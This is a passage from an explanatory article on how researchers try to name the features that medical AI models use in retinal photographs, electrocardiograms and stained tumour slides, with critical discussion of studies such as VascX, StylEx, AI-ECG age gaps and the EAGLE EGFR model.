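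One recent program is VascX, which Vargas Quiros, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Retinalysis-Vascx*, released as open source. Neural networks first mark the arteries, veins and optic disc. The program thins each vessel to a centre line, finds the branch points and joins short segments into longer vessels. It then applies explicit formulas. A simple measure of how much a vessel twists is its length along the centre line divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. To summarise vessel width, the program takes the largest vessels around the disc and repeatedly merges pairs with widths d₁ and d₂ into one imaginary trunk:

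d = c × √(d₁² + d₂²)

The constant c is 0.88 for arteries and 0.95 for veins, so two arteries 100 micrometres wide count as one of about 124.

Vargas Quiros and colleagues checked whether different cameras gave the same measurements for the same eye. Most measurements had an intraclass correlation above 0.5, meaning that more than half of the variation came from differences between eyes and the rest from error. At a correlation of exactly 0.5, that error would shrink an effect size of 0.5 to about 0.35. So even when scientists have named the right feature, predictions based on it can be worse than a network's because the software measures the feature badly.

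Descriptions of commercial products sometimes confuse measuring vessels with learning from photographs. *Waist Circumference Modifies the Association Between a Deep Learning-Derived Retinal Biomarker* (2026) describes a heart-risk score called Reti-CVD as analysing vessel diameter, twisting and the places where arteries press on veins. But the score's developers trained the network on photographs paired with scans of calcium in the heart's arteries. Such training doesn't specify which features the network should use, so the claim that it uses these vessel features needs separate evidence. That evidence is harder for outsiders to obtain because the product's architecture and weights are proprietary.

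### StylEx step by step

Vessel software can't find a sign that nobody thought to measure. StylEx, the image generator from Lang and colleagues, can in principle do so.

1. The researchers train a classifier and then freeze it. They aimed for an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, but the classifiers for high blood sugar and smoking reached only 0.70 and 0.71.
2. They train the generator to copy real photographs, with penalties for two kinds of error: a copy that looks different from the original, and a copy that the classifier scores differently.
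3. A program moves each of the generator's settings by a fixed number of standard deviations. It keeps those that most often change the classifier's output by more than 0.15, and discards those that push it in opposite directions.
4. The mixed panel of experts views each remaining setting as an animation that flickers between the two altered versions of a photograph. A clinician, for the eye pictures an ophthalmologist, proposes what has changed before the whole panel discusses it.

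These are the main findings for the eye, including some from photographs of the outer eye:

| Change in the picture | Effect on the prediction | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Wider retinal veins | Smoker more likely | Known sign |
| Narrower retinal arterioles | High blood pressure more likely | Known sign |
| Spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflection | Cataract more likely | Known signs |
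| Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Low haemoglobin more likely | Known sign |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin more likely | Probable confounder |
| Thicker pale ring around the cornea | High blood sugar less likely | Probable selection effect |
| Paler eyelid margin | High blood sugar more likely | Possible new sign |
| More visible choroidal vessels | Male more likely | Possible new sign, the reverse of earlier findings |

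The known signs show that the method can recover features doctors would recognise. The pale ring shows that a real pattern can mislead. Both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age, so the ring should have raised the prediction. But the photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suspected that the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

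The pale eyelid margin is the most interesting candidate. The panel suggested that it reflects disease of the meibomian glands, which produce oil along the edge of the lid and malfunction more often in people with diabetes. The panel also listed make-up as a possible confounder. This is a serious worry because another classifier trained on the same photographs responded to eyeliner. A proper test would measure lid colour in people without make-up and compare it with blood sugar among people of the same age and sex.

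Lang and colleagues didn't run such tests, so the panel's interpretations remain hypotheses. The choroidal sign does agree with the Japanese measurements in the last section, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of the UK Biobank data.

For some settings, the experts could see the picture change but couldn't clearly describe or explain the change, so the features StylEx had isolated remained unnamed. The method also doesn't measure how much of a classifier's performance the named features recover, so none of them has been shown to be sufficient.

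A single setting may also change several things at once. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, warn that generators of the broad type StylEx uses tend to mix patient characteristics with camera type, image quality and lighting. If one setting altered both pigment and brightness, a panel might name the wrong one. They instead use a diffusion model, which adds noise to a photograph and removes it in small steps while a classifier steers the result towards "diseased" or "healthy". Experts couldn't distinguish its retinal photographs from real ones. But the team tested it on diabetic eye disease, where specialists already know the signs, so the test provides little evidence about whether people could name an unfamiliar sign.

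### Repainting the arteries

A more direct way to test a proposed feature is to change only that feature and see whether the prediction changes. Kwak, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Foundation model-based haemoglobin concentration estimation and anaemia risk assessment*, with a model that estimates haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. They started with DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million everyday images, and adapted it using retinal photographs from one hospital in Seoul. The adapted model had an average error of 0.70 g/dL and explained 68% of the variation in haemoglobin.

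Some of that may come from recognising a person's sex. Men typically have about 2 g/dL more haemoglobin than women. In a group that is half female, with this study's standard deviation of 1.59, that difference would explain about 40% of the variation. Kwak and colleagues report that some of the models they compared did worse than guessing the average when tested within one sex. Sex can't explain everything, because the best model also detected anaemia, defined by separate cut-offs for men and women, with an AUC of 0.917. But at those cut-offs it caught only 36% of cases, because it tends to overestimate low values.

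To find out what the model responded to, the team used software to outline the arteries and changed their brightness or colour saturation by 10%:

| Change to the arteries | Change in estimated haemoglobin |
|---|---|
| 10% brighter | +0.43 g/dL |
| 10% darker | −0.91 g/dL |
| 10% more saturated | +0.90 g/dL |
| 10% less saturated | −0.87 g/dL |

Making the same changes to the whole photograph hardly changed the estimate. Kwak and colleagues conclude that the model responds specifically to the arteries. But changing the whole photograph changes the arteries too, so the estimate can't depend on their absolute brightness. The model more likely responds to the contrast between the arteries and the surrounding tissue. Repainting the veins, or equally thin strips of background, would have shown whether the effect is specific to arteries or occurs with any such contrast.

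This is stronger evidence about the model than a heat map or a panel's opinion, because it tests whether a stated property affects the prediction and in which direction. It is weaker evidence about patients, because photographs with repainted arteries may be unlike any in the training data, and the experiment doesn't show that people with less haemoglobin have duller arteries. Kwak and colleagues didn't measure how well artery colour and brightness alone predict haemoglobin, and they doubt these would be enough.

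## Hidden heart disease, age and sex in the electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat starts with a small bump, the P wave, as an electrical signal spreads through the atria, the heart's two upper chambers. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows as the signal crosses the ventricles, which pump blood out of the heart, and the T wave comes as the ventricles recover. The standard recording lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads, each showing the signal from a different angle. Cardiologists use it to read the heart's rate and rhythm, the overall direction in which the signal travels (the axis), the heights of the waves and the intervals between them. A wide QRS complex, for instance, means the signal is taking unusually long to cross the ventricles.

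Most of these signs are already numbers, so it is easier to compare a network with named features here than in retinal photographs. But a trace contains far more than the standard measurements. Four of the twelve leads can be calculated from the others, and the remaining eight, sampled 500 times a second over ten seconds, produce 40,000 numbers. *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* argues that the standard measurements may miss shapes that carry information about the heart.

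### Three results from the Mayo Clinic

In 2019 a group at the Mayo Clinic published three studies of what networks can predict from the ordinary ECG. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues, 2019) used ECGs and heart scans from 44,959 patients to train a network to identify hearts that pump weakly. The network predicted whether the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out, was 35% or less. Its AUC was 0.93 on 52,870 other patients.

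Some of the network's false alarms may have been early warnings. Among patients who didn't have a weak heart at the time, those the network flagged were about four times as likely to develop one later as those it didn't flag.

The second study concerns atrial fibrillation, in which the atria quiver instead of contracting. The condition can lead to a stroke, but it often comes and goes without symptoms, so a ten-second recording can easily miss it. In *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) tried to detect it from recordings in which the rhythm was normal. They counted patients as positive if any of their ECGs at the clinic had shown atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter, and as negative if it appeared in neither their ECGs nor their records. They trained the network on 454,789 normal-rhythm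 ECGs from 126,526 patients and tested it on 36,280 other patients, 3,051 of whom had recorded atrial fibrillation.

The network's AUC was 0.87 with a single ECG and 0.90 with the highest of a patient's scores from one month. At the chosen cut-off, it identified 79.0% of the cases and correctly cleared 79.5% of the other patients. Since only 8.4% of the patients were positive, about three out of four people it flagged had no recorded atrial fibrillation. Attia and colleagues suggest that some of them had undetected atrial fibrillation.

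Attia, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, trained and tuned two more networks on 499,727 patients and tested them on 275,056. They used only one ECG per patient, because an ECG can identify a person and a network might otherwise recognise people it had trained on. This risk is real, since *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data* describes a network that matches different ECGs from the same person.

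The AUC for sex was 0.97, about the same as from the retina. Age estimates were off by 6.9 years on average and explained 70% of the variation in age. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* reports a similar AUC for sex, 0.947, using another hospital's data from 124,415 people.

*Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* gives a clue to what the sex signal is. It used 29,408 normal ECGs from people aged up to 21. The AUC for predicting sex was as low as 0.61 in younger children and reached about 0.95 in teenagers and young adults. As with the retinal photographs of Japanese schoolchildren, the difference between the sexes grows around puberty, which points to sex hormones. But puberty also changes the shape of the chest, and with it the position of the electrodes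 relative to the heart, so the timing fits either explanation. The networks also did fairly well on newborns, which is harder to explain by body shape.

### Why an error about age can predict death

Researchers study the age gap, the predicted age minus the real one, as a marker of health. A network trained to minimise its squared error learns to estimate the average age of people with a given trace. Scars from a heart attack are more common in older people, so a 50-year-old who has them gets a higher estimate. The network cannot separate ageing from diseases that become more common with age, which is probably why the gap is related to survival.

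Attia and colleagues examined 100 patients who had ECGs spanning at least two decades. Patients whose age the network overestimated by more than seven years more often had high blood pressure, coronary disease or a low ejection fraction. One man's predicted age was far above his real age after several heart attacks. At 54 he received the heart of a 16-year-old, and his predicted age fell to 50. It fell again some years later, after he had lost weight and stopped taking medicine for blood pressure and diabetes. One patient is weak evidence, but if the network estimated only the age of the heart muscle, his predicted age should have fallen much further after the transplant.

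*AI-ECG-derived biological age as a predictor of mortality* examined survival over up to ten years in 48,950 patients with heart disease or acute illness. Patients whose ECG-predicted age was at least eight years above their actual age had a 45% higher risk of death after adjustment for clinical and ECG variables. Those whose predicted age was at least eight years below their actual age had a 12% lower risk.

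The gap has a built-in bias. If the average age is μ and the network explains a share R² of the variation, the best possible estimates for people of age a will average roughly

μ + R²(a − μ)

With the Mayo figures, a mean age of 58.6 and an R² of 0.7, 30-year-olds would get an average estimate of 38.6 and 85-year-olds one of 77.1. Ordinary 30-year-olds would therefore have a gap of almost nine years. In people without significant heart disease, the network in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence–Derived Heart Age with Chronological Age* also overestimated the age of adults up to 30 and underestimated that of adults aged 70 and over. Any study of the gap has to adjust for real age, or it will partly compare the young with the old.

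A network that predicts age more accurately doesn't necessarily give a better marker of health. If it predicted everyone's age perfectly, the gap between predicted and actual age would always be zero and would carry no information about health.

Researchers treat errors about sex similarly. Kim, Kwon and colleagues report in *Electrocardiographic Aging and Sex Misclassification Derived From Artificial Intelligence* that people whose ECG looks old for their age, or looks like the other sex's, are at greater risk of atrial fibrillation. *Prediction of Atrial Fibrillation Risk* combines both measures with genetic data, using the probability of a sex mismatch instead of a yes-or-no error.

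### Newer models

EchoNext, developed at hospitals affiliated with NewYork-Presbyterian, predicts structural heart disease from an ECG. Structural heart disease includes weak pumping, thickened walls, valve disease and fluid around the heart, which doctors normally find by ultrasound. According to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, EchoNext's developers used more than a million pairs of ECGs and ultrasound scans from over 230,000 patients, and the model had an AUC of 0.852 at their own hospitals. JUCM reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved EchoNext.

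Some of the signs EchoNext detects may be ones doctors already know. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* lists changes that valve disease can cause in an ECG, such as signs of an enlarged atrium, a thickened ventricle or slow conduction. Doctors reading these signs by eye miss many cases and raise false alarms, so a network could outperform them by measuring and combining known signs more consistently.

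Another family of models, AIRE, began with a network trained to predict the time until a patient's death. One descendant, described in *Artificial intelligence−enhanced electrocardiography for hypertension*, predicts who will develop high blood pressure, and it keeps its accuracy on ECGs that cardiologists have called normal. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the prediction of future type 2 diabetes mellitus* presents another, AIRE-DM. Patients with a higher predicted risk of diabetes tended to have a longer QRS complex, an abnormal T wave and other recognised ECG changes, as well as more fat around the heart, thicker ventricular walls and higher blood pressure. The network may therefore detect the strain that precedes or accompanies diabetes, but these associations don't show how much of the predicted risk each sign explains.

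A review of 13 studies, *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, reports AUCs of 0.707 to 0.894 for short-term mortality. It cites work in which a network predicted death within a year even from ECGs that doctors had read as normal, and calls this proof that networks identify complex non-linear patterns. The result doesn't prove this, because normal ECGs vary in heart rate, intervals and wave heights, and a simple weighted sum of those could also separate higher from lower risk.

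### Using a score without an explanation

Doctors can act on a prediction without knowing which features it uses. In a trial by Noseworthy and colleagues, about 1,000 people at risk of stroke but with no known atrial fibrillation wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that the monitors detected atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 people the network had rated high-risk (7.6%) and in 6 of the 370 it had rated low-risk (1.6%).

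The trial also compared screening with usual care over a median of 9.9 months. Detection rose from 3.6% to 10.6% in the high-risk group and from 0.9% to 2.4% in the low-risk group, where the difference could be chance. Wearing a monitor for weeks will uncover more atrial fibrillation in almost any group, and the trial wasn't randomised. The difference between the two groups' monitor results, 7.6% and 1.6%, is therefore better evidence that the score is useful. It also partly supports the Mayo group's suggestion about false alarms, although the monitor found no atrial fibrillation in more than nine in ten high-risk people.

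The evidence for ECG models in general is stronger. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) write in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* that these models are the only kind of AI shown to reduce deaths in a randomised trial.

Doctors don't always get the full benefit of an unexplained score. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports that cardiologists' accuracy rose to 69% when they saw EchoNext's score. But EchoNext alone still did significantly better. Its developers, quoted in AJMC's *AI Enhanced ECG Expanding Access and Reducing Costs for Patients*, think this result deserves further study. One possible reason for the gap is that doctors can't tell from a score alone when to overrule it.

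### Testing the standard measurements

The simplest way to name the signal is to check whether measurements that cardiologists already use can replace the network. Attia and colleagues tested five of these measurements, one at a time, as predictors of sex in 35,000 people. The best was QRS duration, with an AUC of 0.683.

By the formula in the first section, QRS duration has a d of about 0.67, compared with 2.62 for the network. It therefore achieves 39% of the network's above-chance performance on the AUC scale, but only 26% on the d scale. The difference in QRS duration is documented and measurable, but far from sufficient to match the network. If all five measurements were as strong as the best one and independent, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.86. The study didn't combine them, so it can't show how far the standard measurements as a set fall short of the network.

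Attia and colleagues say they cannot identify the features behind the predictions because the network combines many interacting factors. This explanation is plausible, but testing five measurements separately doesn't establish it.

Saliency maps have explained little. In the mortality study, they suggested that the age network was most sensitive to the P wave, but this finding at best shows where part of the signal is.

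### Redrawing the heartbeat

Patlatzoglou and colleagues used 1.17 million ECGs from a Boston hospital and 2.2 million from Brazil to predict age, sex and whether the patient would die within five years. They removed information from the ECGs in stages and measured how much worse the predictions became at each stage.

First they replaced the ten-second trace with a single typical beat. Software lines up all the beats and takes the median voltage at each moment, which removes the rhythm and any variation between beats.

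Next they compressed this beat with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network turns the beat's 4,096 numbers into a short list of factors, and its decoder network redraws the beat from them. Kuznetsov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Feature Generation in ECG Using a Variational Autoencoder*, had earlier extracted 25 such factors from a heartbeat and could interpret many of them. Researchers can raise or lower one factor, redraw the beat and see what changes.

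The encoder gives each factor a mean m and a standard deviation s instead of an exact value. Training rewards accurate redrawing but charges each factor a penalty:

½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The penalty is zero when m = 0 and s = 1 for every beat, in which case the factor carries no information. A factor is therefore worth using only if it improves the redrawing by more than the penalty it adds. This favours a few informative factors, ideally each controlling one aspect of the beat. Patlatzoglou and colleagues started with a tight limit on the total information and relaxed it gradually. The final version used 80 factors and about 250 nats (45 bytes) of information. Its redrawn beats differed from the originals by only 0.006 millivolts on average.

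Finally, they used three models to predict the outcomes from the 80 factors: a small neural network, a linear model with one weight per factor, and SCAN. SCAN also works in reverse. Given a label such as "female" or an age, it produces the typical factors, which the decoder can draw as a heartbeat.

| Input and model | Age, average error in years | Sex, AUC | Death within five years, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
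| Full trace, large network | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Typical beat, large network | 7.60 (98%) | 0.93 (95%) | 0.84 (88%) |
| Redrawn beat, large network | 8.33 (85%) | 0.90 (82%) | 0.81 (78%) |
| 80 factors, small network | 8.38 (84%) | 0.91 (86%) | 0.81 (78%) |
| 80 factors, linear model | 10.04 (54%) | 0.84 (64%) | 0.76 (63%) |
| 80 factors, SCAN | 10.76 (41%) | 0.81 (56%) | 0.72 (52%) |

The percentages are approximate shares recovered, calculated from the paper's rounded results. For sex and death, they are based on values of d. For age, they are based on the improvement over guessing the average age, which would be off by about 13 years if ages in the Boston data were normally distributed.

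Nearly all the information about age and sex is in the shape of a single beat. This locates the signal only roughly, since a beat includes every wave in the electrocardiogram. Rhythm matters more for predicting death, which makes sense because an irregular or fast heartbeat can be a sign of illness.

The loss from redrawing is more surprising, because the redrawn beats look almost identical to the originals. A network trained on original beats performed about 9% worse on redrawn ones, so it must have been using details that the autoencoder left out. Patlatzoglou and colleagues mention rare shapes, spikes from pacemakers and faint traces of muscle activity. Some of these could be shortcuts rather than undiscovered physiology. A pacemaker spike, for example, would help to predict age or death without revealing anything new about the heart.

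The largest drop is between the small network and the linear model, which receive the same 80 factors. The small network can use combinations, such as a tall T wave that matters only when the QRS complex is narrow. Patlatzoglou and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the factors are still entangled, with several aspects of the heartbeat mixed together. A better set of factors might let a linear model perform as well. The team's results don't support an earlier study's suggestion that factors from a typical beat could match a network using the full trace.

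The features in SCAN's drawings can be described in words. With age, the axis shifts to the left, the QRS complex becomes lower and wider, and the PR and QT intervals lengthen. Men have larger QRS waves in the leads at the front of the chest, and taller T waves. A wide QRS complex, flat or inverted T waves and P waves that are hard to make out are associated with a higher risk of death. Cardiologists already knew these signs, so they count as verified. But the model that produced the drawings recovers only about half of the full network's performance, and a list in words, without the exact sizes of the changes, would presumably recover less.

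The drawings for age and death both show the axis shifting left and the QRS complex widening. A model that predicts death may therefore be partly estimating age, as the heart-risk models for retinal photographs seem to do.

### Is the fibrillation signal just a diseased atrium?

The network in the atrial fibrillation result may be detecting damage cardiologists already know about. NEJM Journal Watch points out that visible signs of an enlarged left atrium can already suggest atrial fibrillation. If the network relies on such signs, it would be better at detecting them, and there would be no new feature to name.

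Attia and colleagues expected the network to detect the effects of scarring, enlarged muscle cells and stretched chambers. They say other teams had tested individual signs, often features of the P wave, and found none that predicted well enough to be useful. Attia and colleagues think the signs probably interact in ways that standard statistics miss.

This reply is weaker than it sounds because sixteen signs that are nearly useless alone can predict well together without any interaction, as the example in the first section showed. A fair test would compare the network's 0.87 with the result of one regression on all the known P-wave measurements. Attia and colleagues didn't report such a regression, so we don't know how much of the network's performance those measurements can recover. The signal hasn't been located either.

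They also raise the possibility that the rhythm isn't entirely normal. In one study they cite, nearly a quarter of patients examined with an ultrasound probe in the gullet had fibrillation in a small pouch of the left atrium, although their ECGs seemed normal. Ripples in the ECG too small for a reader to notice might reveal this fibrillation. These ripples would be a new sign, and researchers could test for them by comparing ECGs with scans of the pouch taken at the same time.

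The timing of the recordings suggests a less welcome explanation, which is that the model may be detecting traces of a recent episode. Paul Friedman, a co-author of the study, compared the method to looking at the ocean today and knowing there were big waves yesterday, in a press release quoted in Healio's *AI may identify AF in patients during normal sinus rhythm* (2019). In the test, 56% of the normal-rhythm ECGs from patients with atrial fibrillation came within a week of their first recorded episode. The AUC also rose from 0.87 to 0.90 when the team used only the first normal ECG after the episode. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, likewise found that detection worked especially well when they included ECGs taken after the arrhythmia.

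An episode of atrial fibrillation may change the atrium, but doctors also start treatment after one, and the Mayo group had already shown that networks can detect levels of heart-rhythm drugs from an ECG. Part of the signal could therefore come from treatment. Treatment is unlikely to explain all of it, because the people in Noseworthy and colleagues' trial had no atrial fibrillation diagnosis to treat, and the network still separated those at higher risk from those at lower risk. Age could account for some of that separation, since atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age and networks can estimate age well from an ECG.

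## Gene mutations and tumour subtypes from stained tissue slides

When doctors remove a piece of a suspected tumour, a laboratory cuts it into very thin slices and stains them with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. Nearly every cancer diagnosis uses this stain, usually shortened to H&E. The stain shows the size and shape of the nuclei, how the cells are arranged and whether immune cells have entered the tissue. A pathologist uses these features to decide whether the tissue is cancerous and which type of cancer it is.

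A mutation may change a single letter of DNA, and neither dye in the stain reacts to the DNA sequence, so laboratories normally find mutations by sequencing. The result can decide the treatment. In adenocarcinoma, the most common lung cancer, tumours with a mutation in the gene EGFR respond to drugs that block the gene's protein. But sequencing takes two to three weeks and uses up tissue, and a lung biopsy provides very little. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that about a quarter of American lung cancer patients never get an EGFR test.

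A mutation could still leave an indirect trace on the slide if it changes how cells grow, stick together or attract immune cells. A network that found such a trace could predict the mutation within minutes without using more tissue.

### From tiles to a single score

A scanned slide can measure 100,000 pixels across, far too many for a network to process at once. Coudray, Ocampo and colleagues (2018), in *Classification and Mutation Prediction from Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Histopathology Images*, therefore cut 1,634 slides into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, each about a quarter of a millimetre across. They discarded tiles that were mostly empty glass, leaving nearly a million. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides and matching genetic data from many hospitals.

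A genetic test gives one answer for the whole tumour, and nobody knows which tiles show it. Coudray and colleagues gave every tumour tile the answer for its slide during training, then averaged the tile scores to get a prediction for a new slide. Newer models usually learn how much each tile should count. The network turns tile i into a list of numbers hᵢ and summarises the slide as

h = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

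The weights aᵢ, called attention, are positive and add up to 1. If an informative patch covers five of 500 tiles, it makes up 1% of a plain average, but learned weights can give it most of the weight in the summary.

Researchers often display these weights as a heat map. Campanella and colleagues point out that a high weight shows that a tile mattered, but not whether it counted for or against the mutation. *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2026) reports that the maps can also be diffuse, or change when the same model is trained on a different part of the data.

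### Ten genes in lung cancer

Coudray and colleagues first trained a network to tell adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, the other main type in their study, and from normal lung. Its average AUC was 0.97. They kept the tiles it classed as adenocarcinoma and trained a second network on about 320 slides to predict mutations in ten genes. These are the results on 62 other slides:

| Gene | Patients with a mutation | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
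|---|---|---|---|
| STK11 | 15% | 0.856 | 0.709–0.964 |
| EGFR | 12% | 0.826 | 0.628–0.979 |
| SETBP1 | 11% | 0.775 | 0.595–0.931 |
| TP53 | 50% | 0.760 | 0.626–0.872 |
| FAT1 | 11% | 0.750 | 0.512–0.940 |
| KRAS | 28% | 0.733 | 0.580–0.857 |
| KEAP1 | 18% | 0.675 | 0.466–0.865 |
| LRP1B | 34% | 0.656 | 0.513–0.797 |
| FAT4 | 16% | 0.642 | 0.470–0.799 |
| NF1 | 11% | 0.640 | 0.419–0.845 |

The team counted the first six as predictable. The intervals are very wide because 62 slides would include only seven or eight with an EGFR mutation. The study gave convincing evidence that the slides contained some signal of mutations, but it couldn't show how strong that signal was for any one gene.

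On 63 slides from the team's own hospital in New York, the AUC for EGFR fell to 0.687. For the 22 slides with sequencing results, it was 0.750, with a confidence interval that began at 0.500. Coudray and colleagues attribute most of the drop to how the tissue was prepared. The network was trained on frozen tissue, but the hospital had preserved its samples in formalin and wax.

In one of their experiments, a network given images at a quarter of the magnification could still tell the cancer types apart, but its EGFR predictions were no better than chance. The EGFR signal therefore seems to be in fine detail, such as the nuclei, rather than in the broad layout of the tissue. But image compression and scanner sharpness also affect fine detail.

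Coudray and colleagues say they haven't defined the features the network uses. They suggest that it may detect STK11 and TP53 mutations through changes in a cell's shape and its polarity (the difference between its two ends). Mutations in these genes can affect both, and pathologists don't routinely assess either. The researchers didn't measure shape or polarity on the slides, so this is still a hypothesis.

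### A failure of DNA repair

The other founding result concerns microsatellite instability. Microsatellites are stretches of DNA in which a short sequence repeats many times. Cells often make mistakes when copying these stretches, and a repair system normally corrects them. If that system fails, the stretches change length and mutations build up throughout the genome. Doctors test for this instability partly because tumours with it often respond to drugs that help the immune system attack them.

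Jakob Kather's group showed in 2019 that a network could detect microsatellite instability in gastrointestinal cancers from H&E slides. By 2026 this had become one of the most developed uses of AI in colorectal cancer, according to the review *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer*. The review cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies with a pooled sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.86 and an AUC of 0.94. If 150 of 1,000 tumours were unstable, a test with those figures would detect 135 of them and wrongly flag 119 stable ones, so just over half of the flagged tumours would be unstable. Of the 746 tumours it classified as stable, only 15 would be unstable, which makes the test useful for deciding which patients can skip a laboratory test.

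Pathologists already knew what instability tends to look like. Unstable tumours often contain many immune cells and a lot of mucus, and their cells often grow in solid sheets instead of forming glands. The immune cells make sense because a tumour with thousands of mutations makes many abnormal proteins for them to recognise. A network can therefore do well at this task using only features that pathologists can name.

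EGFR and STK11 mutations had no such agreed sign. Earlier studies had linked some mutations to growth patterns in lung adenocarcinoma, but Coudray and colleagues write that it was unclear whether mutations would affect how a lung cancer slide looks at all. Their network failed to detect rearrangements of the ALK gene, even though tumours with them can have known signs, a solid pattern with distinctive "signet ring" cells. Fewer than one in fifteen patients has a rearranged ALK gene, which probably left too few examples to learn from.

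### Testing for EGFR in a working hospital

Newer models start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned, mostly without labels, to summarise tissue by training on a huge number of slides. Campanella and colleagues built EAGLE by further training one such model, Prov-GigaPath, on 5,174 lung slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York.

On 1,742 other slides from the same centre, EAGLE had an AUC of 0.847. It did much better on tumours in the lung (0.90) than on tumours that had spread elsewhere (0.75). On slides from other sources, its AUC was 0.870 for Mount Sinai in New York, 0.808 for Munich, 0.772 for Gothenburg and 0.860 for TCGA. The paper combines these into an AUC of 0.870 on 1,484 slides, but that count includes repeat scans of the same glass slides on different machines. The number of separate slides is closer to 950.

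EAGLE's scores for the same slide on two scanners had correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. Campanella and colleagues see this as evidence of robustness, and the AUC at Mount Sinai stayed between 0.870 and 0.884 on all three machines. But a correlation of 0.83 means that about 30% of the variation in one scanner's scores is not explained by the other's, even though the tissue is identical.

The team then ran a silent trial, in which the model scored new patients' slides as they arrived but didn't influence their care. Over four months and 197 lung samples, the AUC was 0.890. The median wait for a result was 44 minutes, compared with two days for the hospital's rapid genetic test and 18 days for full sequencing. The proposed procedure accepts the model's result when its score is very low or very high and uses the rapid test only for samples in between. At the loosest cut-offs, this would have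 avoided 43% of rapid tests. Of the samples the combined procedure classified as negative, 96.3% were truly negative, compared with 95.4% for the rapid test alone in earlier patients.

*Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* (2026) describes an independent test of EAGLE and another open model, DeepGEM. The two performed almost equally on TCGA, with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.88, but on 1,759 patients from another American cancer centre, EAGLE scored 0.83 and DeepGEM only 0.68.

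EAGLE's mistakes give the best clue to what it responds to. In tumours that it confidently but wrongly called EGFR-positive, Campanella and colleagues found other mutations that switch on similar growth signals, such as insertions in ERBB2, a close relative of EGFR. The mutated tumours it missed were often samples with little intact tissue, or tumours that looked unusual for EGFR, for instance because they were full of immune cells. EAGLE may therefore detect an appearance that several related mutations share. Or it may detect tumours in people who never smoked, since EGFR and ERBB2 mutations are both more common in that group. The paper doesn't test this, although it would be fairly easy to compare EAGLE's scores in smokers and non-smokers with the same mutation status.

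The model can't replace sequencing. Campanella and colleagues say a positive result needs confirmation before treatment, partly because different EGFR mutations are treated with different drugs.

### Genes that remain hard to predict

EGFR mutations are among the easier ones to predict. *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers* (2024) covers thousands of models for many kinds of biomarker, which are measurable properties that help with diagnosis or treatment. Mutations in driver genes, which push a cancer to grow, were the hardest to predict, with an average AUC of 0.636. By the formula in the first section, that corresponds to an effect size d of about 0.5, compared with 1.7 for EAGLE in its silent trial. The top 1% of models reached an AUC of 0.909, but with so many models, some of the best scores will be partly due to luck.

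In colorectal cancer, the 2026 review rates predictions of instability and BRAF mutations as good enough for clinical use, but not predictions of KRAS, NRAS or PIK3CA mutations. KRAS and NRAS mutations are important in practice because they rule out some drugs.

*Deep learning integrates histopathology and proteogenomics at a pan-cancer level* (2023) reports higher AUCs, 0.939 for EGFR and 0.834 for KRAS, but no significant result for BRCA2, JAK1 or MTOR. Figures from models that cover many cancers need careful interpretation, because a model tested on a mix of organs can score well by recognising the organ. EGFR mutations, for instance, are common in lung cancer and rare in most other cancers.

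### Breast cancer subtypes

A molecular subtype is a group of tumours with similar gene activity. In breast cancer, the PAM50 system sorts tumours by the activity of 50 genes. Hospitals usually use a rougher version based on three proteins: the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and a growth receptor called HER2. Detecting these proteins normally takes an extra stain for each.

*Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* describes networks that predict the status of three biomarkers from H&E slides, and two ways of investigating how they do it. In the first, the researchers group patches of tissue that produce similar activity inside the network and look for what each group has in common. The second, called TCAV, starts from a feature people can already name. The researchers collect examples of the feature, find the direction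 in which those examples shift the network's internal activity, and check whether a small step in that direction raises the prediction.

The networks mostly learned known associations. One exception was that they tended to classify mucus-producing tumours as negative for the oestrogen and progesterone receptors, when most such tumours are positive. This looks like an error caused by too few of these tumours in the training data.

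The paper also warns that people tend to see and describe only what they already know. TCAV can't avoid this problem, because someone has to choose the feature first. Grouping patches can in principle reveal a new feature, as long as someone can describe it.

### The hospital's signature

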